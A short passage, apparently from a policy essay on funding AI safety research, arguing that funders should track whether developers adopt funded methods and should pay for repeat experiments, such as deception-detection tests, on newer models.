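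Another good sign is that developers adopt a method, especially if it changes a decision about releasing a model. The safety documents that developers publish with each model could list the methods they used. But developers might adopt a publicly funded technique because it makes training cheaper, so the funder should ask which risk it reduced.

Funders should also pay for important experiments to be repeated on new models a year or two later. If a method for detecting deception works on the model it was designed for but fails on the next three, the grant has produced little lasting knowledge. A shared computing centre could reserve a small part of its capacity for these repeat tests, since academics get little credit for them and may not apply for computing time to run them.
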